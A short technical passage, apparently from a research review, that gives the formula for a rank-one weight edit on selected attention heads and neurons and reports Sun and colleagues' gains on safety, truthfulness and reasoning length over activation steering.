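ΔW = λv̂kᵀ, where k is proportional to Wᵀv

and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Since k·h is proportional to v·(Wh), the edit amplifies or reduces what the component already writes along v on each input h. The strength λ depends on the cosine similarity between v and Wμ, the component's output for its mean input. It is exactly zero when that similarity is small, so unrelated heads and neurons stay unchanged.

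With performance on other tasks held equal, this beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness, and shortened the models' reasoning by 12.2% more. These gains are evidence for changing selected weights over adding one vector everywhere, but not for learned parameter components, because Sun and colleagues edited ordinary heads and neurons and took the directions from activations.
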